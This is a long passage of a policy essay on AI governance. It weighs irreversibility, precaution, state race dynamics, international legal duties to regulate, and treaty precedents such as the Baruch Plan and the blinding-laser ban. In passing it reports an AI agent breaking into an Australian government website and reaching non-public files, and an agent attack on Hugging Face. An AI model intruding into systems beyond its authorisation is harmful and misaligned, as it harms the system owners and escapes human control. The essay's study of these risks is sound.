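Waiting yields 9, and a trial that the company can end yields slightly more. A trial that nobody can end is worse than waiting for a reliable laboratory result, but far better than abstaining if use is the only way to learn. When one copy can do all the damage, a small release is worse than a full one, because it runs the same risk for a tenth of the first-period benefit. Staged release therefore suits the risks of fraud or disruption at work much better than those of weapons or loss of control. For weapons and loss of control, only the stages that the developer can contain are useful.

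In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that decides how far to scale up a technology it cannot scale back. The model includes both kinds of learning, since time and use may each reveal dangers. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may care less about harm to others or gain more than its share if things go well. The best policy in their model is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the technology may grow in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives.

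The regulator sets the speed limit at the pace it would choose itself, given what it knows. If the firm has private reasons for worry, it can go more slowly, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this never leaves society worse off than if the regulator had been in charge. The speed limit gives the best worst-case result, whatever the firm knows. If the number of technology levels is finite, it is also the only policy with this property that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that a slower pace gives people time to develop protective measures as well as to learn.

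This is probably the best theoretical case for staging AI. But the model has one firm and one regulator who can see how far the technology has gone and enforce the cap. With several companies in several countries, a firm that slows down may only let another overtake it, and a regulator may not know what is running inside a private data centre.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is an attempt to turn this reasoning into a rule for governments. Its weak form only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay, leaving open what governments should do and how much they should spend. Its strong form requires governments to prohibit or restrict a risky activity until someone has shown that it is safe. The 2023 pause letter came close to the strong form, since it called for protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

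Stewart, in *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*, rejects the strong form, arguing that uncertainty alone does not justify restrictions. But he wants regulators to consider people's aversion to large losses and the value of learning more before a risky activity begins. This is close to the argument from option value, a connection Gollier and Treich (2003) also draw in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*.

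Druzin and colleagues start from the weak form, but elsewhere they describe a principle that calls for "extreme caution" when an innovation might do serious harm and nobody knows how likely that is. The weak form alone cannot support their conclusion that states have a duty to regulate, because a government also needs some reason to think its rules will do more good than harm. Whether international law recognises such a duty is a separate question.

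The best-known critic of the strong form, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that it forbids everything, including precaution. A country that bans nuclear power to avoid an accident may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people. A regulator that holds back a new drug until its safety is certain may let patients die without it. Both the ban and the delay carry risks, so the strong form prohibits them too. Sunstein thought that people fail to notice this because they apply the principle only to the dangers that come to mind most easily.

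The objection defeats a rule against ever taking an uncertain risk of serious harm, because anyone who wanted to ban an AI system under that rule would first have to prove that the ban was safe. It does not show that the risks of acting and waiting are equal, and Sunstein did not claim that it did. He later defended narrower principles for irreversible and catastrophic harms, under which governments would give something up to keep their options open and take particular care to avoid the worst outcomes. Most supporters of early rules on AI could accept that version, but they would then have to compare the dangers of acting with those of waiting, which the absolute rule had seemed to make unnecessary.

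Gollier and Treich warn in *Precautionary principle* that interest groups may exploit gaps in the evidence, and that governments may use precaution to disguise protectionism. For example, a government that wanted to keep out foreign AI models could easily claim that they might be dangerous.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

In the worked example, irreversible deployment of a dangerous system causes a loss of 200. If the loss is *C* instead, waiting is better whenever the risk *p* is above 10/(10 + *C*). For a loss of ten million, a risk of about one in a million justifies waiting. If the loss is infinite, any risk justifies it, and no benefit from AI could outweigh that risk. People who count all the generations that extinction would prevent can easily arrive at losses this large.

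If a calculation gives the same answer whatever the evidence, something is wrong with it. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an astronomical reward. You are almost sure he is lying, but he can always name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. By the same reasoning, a one-in-a-billion chance that AI will destroy humanity would be a reason to stop, but an equal chance that it will save humanity from a pandemic would be a reason to hurry.

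One solution is to ignore probabilities below some limit, but small risks add up. If each release of a new model carried a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, a regulator who ignored every risk that small would face a 39% chance of at least one catastrophe in 500 releases. It makes more sense to apply the limit to the whole series of releases than to each one.

Another approach is to cap how good or bad an outcome can be. As Acemoglu and Lensman report, the economist Charles Jones studied an economy in which AI speeds up growth but might cause extinction. Whether to use the AI depended crucially on how averse people were to risk and on whether there was a limit to how much consumption could improve their lives. If there is, people who are already rich have less to gain from further growth, and so less reason to risk their lives for it.

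The genie argument does not depend on tiny probabilities if the risk is anywhere near the survey figures. Even the superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is about one in 260, and people buy insurance against smaller risks. Someone who thinks the true figure is one in a billion can reasonably reject the argument. Supporters should reply with evidence about the probability, because raising their estimate of the loss would repeat the mugger's trick of offsetting a tiny probability with a huge stake.

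### Early rules can be hard to reverse too

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that the costs of a policy may be irreversible, just as the damage it is meant to prevent may be. Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, describe how lasting damage is a reason for stricter policy, while unrecoverable spending is a reason for a more relaxed one.

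The most obvious drawback of early rules is the loss of medicines and wealth. If the rules delay a cure by ten years, people whom it would have saved will die in that time. Even the prospect of rules can discourage invention. Gans cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, which found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible.

Supporters can reply that a delay postpones most benefits without destroying them. That is true for humanity as a whole, but it doesn't help someone who is ill now. Supporters can also reply that a narrow rule would still let people use existing systems to search for drugs. This reply is stronger, but it depends on how much of the benefit requires the systems that the rule would forbid.

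Governments may also base their rules on the wrong measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was above this threshold and that the more capable DeepSeek-V3 was well below it. A treaty that included such a threshold could soon cover the wrong models, and companies that had built their businesses around it would lobby to keep it. The AI Act sensibly lets the European Commission adjust the threshold and designate models below it. But a bad choice can also become locked in without rules. Gans notes that military needs shaped the early choice of nuclear reactor designs, and that the industry kept using them even though other designs might have been safer and more efficient. If AI developers all adopt one dangerous method, governments may find it equally hard to change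 course later.

A more serious worry is that rules could concentrate power. Licences favour the largest companies, and a treaty might let a few governments run advanced AI in their own laboratories while forbidding everyone else to do so. At the extreme, a body with sole control of superintelligence might become impossible to remove. A permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, so supporters of early rules cannot dismiss this risk as an ordinary drawback of regulation. They can answer that an unregulated race may also end with one winner, and that banning a system for everyone, including governments, would give nobody such control. The second point supports a universal ban over licences for a few, although a ban would give up more of the benefits.

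Finally, rules could lead developers to work in secret. A company that needs permission to release a model, but not to use it internally, has a reason to keep its best model to itself. A government that signs a ban might continue the work in a military laboratory, where no outside researcher could report a problem. Supporters of early rules can reply that much of the work is already secret and that large data centres are hard to hide. The risk of secrecy is therefore a strong objection to rules that apply only at release, but a weaker one to rules that cover training and internal use, provided inspectors have access.

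### Which irreversibility matters more?

The worked example can include rules that are hard to repeal. Suppose the government imposes a one-period ban that has a 50% chance of staying in force even if the system turns out to be safe. The value of waiting falls by half, to 5 − 5*p*, and the risk needed to justify the ban rises from 4.8% to about 7.0%. If the ban can never be lifted, the government cannot act on what it learns, so the threshold is 9.1%, the same as if it learned nothing by waiting.

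Two periods is a short time, however. If a safe system would yield 10 in each of 20 periods, and later periods count as much as earlier ones, a one-period delay is still justified when the chance that the system is dangerous is above 4.8%, because the delay still gives up only one period's benefit. A permanent ban now gives up 200 if the system is safe to avoid a loss of 200 if it is dangerous, so it is justified only when that chance is above 50%. The more valuable the technology, the more it matters that governments can lift the ban, unless the possible loss grows too. It would grow in the case of extinction, because everything people might have gained from other sources would also be lost.

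*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls a change practically irreversible if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. By that definition most treaties are reversible, because governments have repealed or abandoned many of them, and people who regret a rule can still campaign against it. Extinction is completely irreversible, and so is the release of model weights once enough people have copied them. This difference strengthens the case for early rules, but only for rules that leave the power to change them in many hands, since a world authority with a monopoly on the most powerful AI might also be irreversible.

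Irreversible harm is a stronger reason to act early when a single copy of a system could do enormous damage and research could reveal the danger before release. This supports a temporary rule against publishing the weights of models that can help to make a pathogen. If a model proves harmless, its developer can publish it a year later, and people can use a hosted version in the meantime. When the developer can withdraw the system and its failures are small and visible, the greater concern is that the rule itself may be hard to reverse. A permanent ban on AI tutors, for instance, would deprive children of whatever help the tutors offer in order to avoid harms that schools could notice and correct.

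A ban on superintelligence is harder to judge, because the possible loss and the possible benefit are both enormous and nobody can test a system that does not exist. If researchers can learn enough from weaker systems to tell whether a stronger one would be controllable, a ban that governments can lift would delay superintelligence but leave them free to allow it later. Otherwise, waiting will never produce the evidence governments need, and they will have to decide how much risk to accept without it.

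## Why would the rules have to be international, and does the law already require them?

A government can restrict AI development only by people and companies within its reach. If a developer elsewhere publishes the weights of a dangerous model, copies will spread just as easily to countries that banned it. Hacking crosses borders too. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and reached non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Australian rules on AI development could hardly have prevented this, since OpenAI is an American company.

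This gives every state an interest in other states' rules, but restraint by only a few states can still help. Suppose five countries each have a developer whose work carries a 2% risk of a worldwide catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the total is 9.6%. If four of the developers cut their risk to 0.2% each and the fifth does nothing, the total falls to 2.8%. But the fifth may take on the customers and engineers that the others turn away, and rush its work. If its own risk rises to 10%, the total is 10.7%, higher than before anyone held back. One careless developer can therefore undo the restraint of the rest, but only if their restraint makes that developer much more dangerous.

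### The race between states

Governments also fear falling behind. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that September that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way (The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*). The table below shows such a race between two states, A and B. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's. The figures are invented, on the assumption that neither state expects to lose control of its systems.

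| No fear of losing control | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

State A does better by racing whatever State B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to hold back do little to prevent it, because each state gains by breaking its promise even when it is certain the other will keep its own, so a treaty would need penalties.

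Now suppose both states believe that racing may produce a system nobody can control, which would harm them equally, whoever built it. If one state races, each has an expected loss of 3. If both race, the expected loss for each rises only to 4, because two states using similar methods would often fail for the same reasons.

| Both fear losing control | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
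| **A races** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

Racing against a rival that holds back now yields 2, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so neither state has a reason to start racing if both are holding back. But once both are racing, neither has a reason to stop alone, since it would get −3 instead of −2. With these figures, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. A treaty could then work without penalties if inspections or other evidence gave each state that much confidence.

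More generally, if a lone racer imposes an expected loss of *x* on each state and a second racer adds *y*, mutual restraint is stable when *x* is above 2. When *y* is also above 2, each state should hold back whatever the other does. If losing control would mean a loss of 100 for each state, both conditions are met when each racer adds more than two percentage points to the risk of losing control.

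Both states have to believe in the danger. If B thinks it is imaginary, B will race, and A will then race too, even though A fears the result. A state may also accept the danger but conclude that the world would be safer if it won the race, because it considers itself the more careful developer. Its rival might reason the same way.

### Is the race a choice?

In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, on 23 September 2026, Bengio rejected the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. He told the council that the race is "not a law of nature" but the result of the companies' choices, and that everyone loses it. The companies had said they would slow down if they could, and he answered that they can.

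He is right that somebody decides to fund each new model, but people can choose freely and still all end up worse off, as in the prisoner's dilemma. To avoid that, the racers must see that winning would harm them too, or somebody must change the payoffs. Bengio seems to accept this. He said that nobody should count on the companies to slow down, and he called for international agreements and licences for the most advanced systems.

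Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument at the same meeting. He promised that his company would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each system safe, but said the problem was bigger than any one company and needed common global standards for testing, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. A common standard would also keep Anthropic from being at a disadvantage for being more careful than its competitors.

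It is harder to tell whether Washington and Beijing believe that losing control of AI would hurt them equally. Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer cooperation across borders, but the country that is behind has more to gain from a slowdown, so his words are weak evidence of fear. The Times of Israel reported that the two governments discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. This is better evidence, because neither government would have much use for such a system if it thought it was safe from AI accidents.

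### Could national law do most of the work?

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that governments cannot govern a technology they do not understand. He wanted international bodies to share good practice and help countries build their own expertise instead of setting up a global regulatory scheme.

There are good arguments for starting with national rules. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and those companies depend on a few chip suppliers. The worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 required no diplomatic negotiation. A national legislature can also amend a law much faster than many governments can amend a treaty. Even supporters of a global body should want national expertise, since the body would need trained inspectors.

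But American law reaches only American companies and those that need American products. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are only months behind the leading closed ones, so even under a strict American law, models with comparable abilities would soon be available. Such a law might also push users toward foreign models. Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue told the council that when the company turned to a less restricted model in July, it used a Chinese one.

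American and Chinese law together would cover far more than either would alone. The two governments could pass matching laws without a treaty among 190 states, though each would want proof that the other was enforcing its law. International rules therefore need not include every country at first. An agreement between these two might achieve most of what global rules would, as long as they have nearly all the leading developers.

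That condition would end if other countries learned to make advanced chips, or if better training methods let small companies build dangerous models with ordinary chips. It would also end if someone stole or published the weights of a dangerous model, or if a leading developer moved to a country with laxer rules. Druzin and colleagues think the barriers are falling fast. They suggest that organised human life would probably not have survived the twentieth century if people could have built nuclear weapons in a basement from hardware-shop materials, and that AI may soon be similarly easy to build.

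If people could build dangerous AI at home, a treaty would fail along with national law, because governments that cannot enforce a ban within their own borders cannot promise other countries that they will. International rules add most to national law when large organisations in several countries can build a dangerous system but smaller groups cannot. That is roughly the situation in 2026, and nobody knows how long it will last.

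### From precaution to a duty to regulate

States may not need to agree on everything from scratch. Druzin and colleagues argue in four steps that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction.

1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it is not confined to the environment.
2. It requires states to act against grave but uncertain threats, and does not merely allow them to.
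3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from such threats, including threats that private companies create.
4. Extinction by AI is a threat of this kind, so states must regulate AI.

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, covers only "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". Treaties on the ozone layer, climate and biodiversity contain similar language. Druzin and colleagues show that the principle has spread to public health. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may provisionally restrict food imports when the evidence is insufficient, and European Union courts apply the principle to medicines and consumer safety.

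A customary rule binds states whether or not they have signed anything, but it requires a general practice that states follow because they believe the law demands it. Many states' use of the precautionary principle in particular treaties does not make it binding everywhere. Druzin and colleagues fairly cite the authorities against them. A WTO panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary principle. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making it customary. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst accepts it as general law, but only for the environment.

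The closest recent authority is the International Court of Justice's climate opinion of July 2025. The Court classed precaution among the "guiding principles" that help states interpret and apply other rules, but it treated the duties to prevent significant environmental harm and to cooperate as customary law in their own right. UNRIC's *Climate*, a summary from a UN information centre, reports that the precautionary principle "applies in full", which is stronger than the Court's conclusion. The first step is therefore doubtful for AI, because although precaution has influence outside environmental law, no court has yet made it a free-standing duty there.

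The second step has some judicial support. In 2011, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states sponsoring seabed mining must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the science is incomplete. It based this on due diligence, a state's legal duty to take reasonable steps against serious harm arising from its territory or from activities under its control. Other lawyers, including the late James Crawford, have read the precautionary principle as justifying rules but not requiring states to make them.

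Under that weaker reading, precaution could still protect governments that wanted to act, but it would not compel the others. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the WTO's appeal judges ruled that a government may base its health policy on the views of a respected minority of scientists. A country that banned imports of a dangerous AI product could use the same argument if an exporter complained.

Druzin and colleagues also want developers to have to prove that their systems are safe, since developers have most of the information. They admit that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks enough international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to interpret a treaty as requiring it, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills. Bengio was therefore proposing new law when he asked the Security Council to make developers demonstrate safety to independent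 experts.

### Does a speculative threat trigger the right to life?

Human rights law binds states and places no direct duties on AI companies. But states must protect people's lives from others, including private industry, and from natural disasters. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights added that a state can be responsible for significant environmental damage that harms people abroad if the cause lies in its territory or under its control. Druzin and colleagues chose the right to life partly because courts and committees already exist to hear complaints about violations of it.

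The difficulty is how certain the danger must be. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about a threat to particular people, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to life. In 1997, neighbours of a Swiss power station failed in their challenge to the renewal of its licence because they could not show that it put them in specific, grave and imminent danger. On present evidence, the risk of extinction from AI would not meet these tests.

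The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, applies a looser test. In 2019 it said that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and that a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. Druzin and colleagues point out that the Committee has since considered a threat 10 to 15 years away, when Torres Strait islanders complained that Australia was not protecting them from rising seas. However, the Committee did not find a violation of the right to life in that case, partly because Australia still had time to act. A government could make the same argument about AI, unless the claimant could show that the point of no return would come sooner.

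The European cases on dangerous activities give only limited support to the claim that the law already requires international rules on AI. They concern hazards such as a rubbish tip and a reservoir close to people's homes. Engineers understood how these could cause deaths, even though nobody knew when they would. Experts disagree about whether there is any way AI could cause human extinction. The Committee explicitly supports precaution, but in a passage about climate change and environmental damage rather than AI.

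Lesser harms from AI are much easier to foresee. After July 2026, the American government could not plausibly claim it had no warning that AI agents might break into other people's computers. If such an attack could endanger lives, for instance by disabling a hospital, the duty to protect life would probably require some supervision. The European Court has said that rules for dangerous activities must cover their licensing, operation, security and supervision. Such rules would also reduce the risk of a larger loss of control. A lawyer might therefore get much of what Druzin and colleagues want without asking a court to decide whether AI could kill everyone.

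### The no-harm rule

Besides human rights law, the argument can rest on the duties states owe each other. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal ruled on a Canadian smelter whose smoke had damaged American land. It held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another. In 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held more broadly that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states.

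The climate opinion describes the modern environmental version of the duty. States must use all the means reasonably available to them to prevent significant harm, but do not breach the duty merely because harm occurs. They may have to assess risks, pass and enforce rules, and notify or consult other states. The duty applies to global problems as well as direct damage to a neighbour, and it can arise before any harm has happened. According to *A landmark climate verdict*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, states owe this duty to the international community as a whole. In principle, a state could therefore complain even if it had not been harmed itself.

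Several parts of this reasoning would suit AI well. The International Court of Justice judges a risk by its probability and severity together, so an unlikely disaster can count if it would be bad enough. The court says states must cooperate because uncoordinated efforts "may not lead to a meaningful result", and this applies to an AI race at least as well as to emissions. Blame might also be easier to assign for AI than for climate change, to which every country contributes. For example, investigators traced the attack on Hugging Face to one company in one country.

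But the Court was applying a rule about the environment. An engineered pathogen might fall under it, but a cyberattack or an AI takeover would fit better under the broader rule from 1949, which requires that the state knew what was happening. The Court also set a stringent standard for climate because, relying on the UN's climate science panel, it considered the risk "indisputably established". There is no comparable consensus on the risk from AI. A clear finding from the new UN scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, would make it harder for governments to plead ignorance. Until then, due diligence probably requires states with leading developers to investigate the risk and supervise the most dangerous work, but it is unlikely to require a ban on superintelligence.

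The Court also noted that it can only identify existing law and must not "anticipate the law before the legislator has laid it down". A judge could cite that sentence in refusing to extend the climate opinion to AI.

### What would a breach mean in practice?

A claimant would have to win before the catastrophe. Druzin and colleagues concede that a duty to prosecute the developers may seem moot once AI has ended humanity, though it would still matter after a smaller attack. A successful early claim would probably lead to an order or recommendation that the government assess the danger and pass suitable rules of its own choosing.

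It is harder to find a court that could enforce the right to life. Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights bind European states, but the leading developers are mostly American and Chinese. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but does not let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and China signed the Covenant in 1998 without ratifying it. The right to life still binds both countries as customary law, but the International Court of Justice can decide disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

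The climate opinion is not legally binding. *Climate justice* (2025) says the opinion prepares the way for reparation claims, but the Court did not decide whether any particular state had broken the law. Reparations are also a poor remedy for irreversible harm, because no payment could make up for extinction, though the prospect of paying might deter a company or government that expects to survive.

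A legal duty can still create political pressure. Officials who want AI regulation can tell their ministers that the law calls for it, and other governments can ask what risk assessments a country has made. This pressure works best on governments that care about being seen to obey the law.

### A duty to regulate is not a treaty

If all four of their steps were sound, Druzin and colleagues would have shown that each state must regulate AI, but they expressly leave open the form of regulation. One country might comply by requiring licences and another by making developers liable for damage. A duty to cooperate would not oblige states to sign a treaty either. In 2001 the law of the sea tribunal told Ireland and Britain to exchange information about the risks of a British nuclear fuel plant and devise ways to deal with them, but left the two countries to work out the measures.

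A treaty can set specific targets and rules that no judge could derive from customary law. In climate law, custom requires states to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, but the aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C and each government's obligation to submit a more demanding plan every five years come from the Paris Agreement. For AI, a judge likewise could not derive from custom the computing power above which a company must let inspectors into its data centre, or decide who would employ the inspectors.

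Customary law binds states that refuse to join a treaty, and nobody has to negotiate it. But it doesn't reduce *L* to zero in the timing argument for early rules, because governments can dispute what a broad duty requires until a court tells them. The UN General Assembly asked for the climate opinion in March 2023, according to A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis*, and the Court delivered it 28 months later, on a subject that already had three major treaties and decades of agreed science. At that pace, a request about AI in December 2026 would bring a non-binding answer in the spring of 2029.

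## Has the world agreed rules before a dangerous technology spread?

Supporters of early rules on AI often appeal to precedent. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that "we have governed global risks before", from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. Governments have agreed many rules on such risks, but they have less often done so before the technology arrived, as the genie argument requires.

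| Case | Talks began | Opened for signature or adopted | In force | Already in use? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan for atomic energy | 1946 | Never | Never | Yes, against two cities | Failed; first Soviet bomb test in 1949 |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1966 | 1967 | 1967 | Satellites yes, nuclear weapons in orbit no | No known nuclear weapon in orbit |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | 1968 | 1970 | Yes, five states had nuclear weapons | Nine states have them now |
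| Biological Weapons Convention | 1969 | 1972 | 1975 | Yes, several states had made them | The Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1982 | 1987 | 1989 | Yes, worldwide | Production of the main chemicals has almost ended |
| Ban on blinding laser weapons | 1994 | 1995 | 1998 | Prototypes, and at least one model on sale | No known widespread use |
| Autonomous weapons | 2014 | An accord is due by 2028 | Not yet | Yes, reportedly on a small scale | Undecided |

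Here, talks count as having begun when governments formally took up the subject, though someone had usually proposed the idea years earlier. Only two of the five treaties that came into force banned weapons that no army had yet put into service: nuclear weapons in orbit and blinding lasers.

### The Baruch Plan

Scientists worried about a nuclear arms race before anyone had tested a bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took his concerns to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt that August, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) points out that the General Assembly created it the next month with its first resolution.

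The American proposal began as a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led its technical advisers. They doubted that inspection alone would work, because the same uranium and much of the machinery can serve a power station or a bomb, so an inspector would have to guess what a government intended. They proposed that an international agency own the world's uranium and thorium and run the dangerous plants. Any national government that ran such a plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it claimed to be making. The United States would give up its own bombs once the controls were working.

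The financier Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman had chosen for the task, presented the plan on 14 June 1946. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," he told the commission (quoted in Williams, 2005). Baruch had made the plan tougher than the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which relied more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. He wanted punishment for violators to be certain, with no member of the Security Council able to veto it.

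A few days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. States would first ban and destroy all atomic weapons, then discuss controls, and the veto would remain. On 1 July the United States exploded an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, which probably made agreement harder.

Both governments had understandable objections. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit foreign inspectors while only America had the bomb. In return, America offered what *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls "a pinky promise" to disarm later. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union, which was building its own. In December the commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not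 work without Soviet consent. Negotiations continued until the Soviet test of 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. The two powers distrusted each other, had conflicting interests around the world and expected very different things from an agreement. By the middle of 1946, even the American government had given up whatever hope it had of reaching one. Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. But Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into this one case, since a large shock might have changed the outcome.

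The episode also offers some encouragement to supporters of early rules, because the only country with the bomb officially proposed to hand the technology to an international body, which few people would have thought possible two years earlier. In a passage reprinted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that such radical proposals become possible when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is already in crisis. Negotiators on AI have nothing comparable to the situation in 1946, when everyone had seen what had happened to Hiroshima and the negotiating governments had just fought a catastrophic war as allies.

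Negotiators of global AI rules would, however, face the same dispute over who must act first. A treaty that froze AI at its present level would preserve the American lead, so China would have reason to object. It would be just as hard to persuade the United States to accept a treaty that required the leading developers to stop while others caught up.

### The ban on blinding lasers

At a Red Cross conference in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland raised the problem of lasers built to blind soldiers. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and these could damage eyes by accident. A weapon designed to damage eyes would be small, silent and fairly cheap, and doctors could not repair a burned retina. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held expert meetings on the subject between 1989 and 1991, and government experts took it up in 1994.

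By then the weapons were close to use. The US Army was developing a laser that soldiers could mount on a rifle, and a Chinese state company was advertising a portable one at arms fairs. The American government at first opposed a ban, partly because it feared that a ban would restrict its other lasers. Human Rights Watch publicised the American programmes in 1995, and veterans' groups joined the campaign. Weeks before the decisive conference opened in Vienna, the Pentagon renounced lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It cancelled the rifle-mounted system that October.

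States adopted the ban on 13 October 1995 as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that regulates particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons. The protocol forbids lasers designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, and forbids states to transfer them to anyone. It allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily and does not cover blindness caused accidentally by a range-finder. No inspectors check that states comply. The ban came into force in July 1998, 12 years after Sweden and Switzerland raised the matter, and no army is known to have used such weapons widely since.

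The ban on blinding lasers is the best precedent for banning a weapon before it spreads, and it shows that proof of large-scale harm is not always necessary. But doctors already knew what a laser would do to a retina, whereas supporters of AI rules are asking governments to act while the mechanism of harm is still in dispute. Armies also gave up very little, because they kept the lasers they valued and had many other ways to disable an enemy.

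### Autonomous weapons

The same convention now hosts talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Its members decided in 2013 to discuss them, and experts first met in 2014, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. After a further three years of work, a group of government experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch says in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends With Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons. A treaty on those lines might restrict how armies use autonomous weapons but leave companies free to build them. The limits would then come too late for anyone worried about irreversibility.

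In October, 163 states voted for a UN resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China was among nine that abstained. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* describes how the next month's conference in Geneva began with a dispute over Russia's objections to letting observers take part. The United States had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding text, while the ICRC wanted the work done in one year.

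On 21 November, the states agreed to "elaborate" an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. Government experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but large arms producers opposed them. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story.

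The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has not banned autonomous weapons. Campaigners often blame its consensus rule, which lets any of its 128 parties, including Russia and the United States, block a decision. But its ban on blinding laser weapons passed under the same rule. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban because armies want them. Activists say that some have already attacked targets in a few conflicts, though armies have not adopted them widely.

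If the accord is binding, states adopt it in November 2028, and ratification takes as long as it did for the laser ban, it will come into force in August 2031, 17 years after the experts first met. Some states may prefer to negotiate outside the convention, as supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s. Those supporters finished a treaty in little more than a year, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* notes that several European countries have recently left the treaty because they feel threatened by Russia. A treaty among willing states might be useful for a weapon that many countries make. For advanced AI, it would achieve much less if the United States and China stayed out, because they have most of the leading developers.

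### What separates success from failure?

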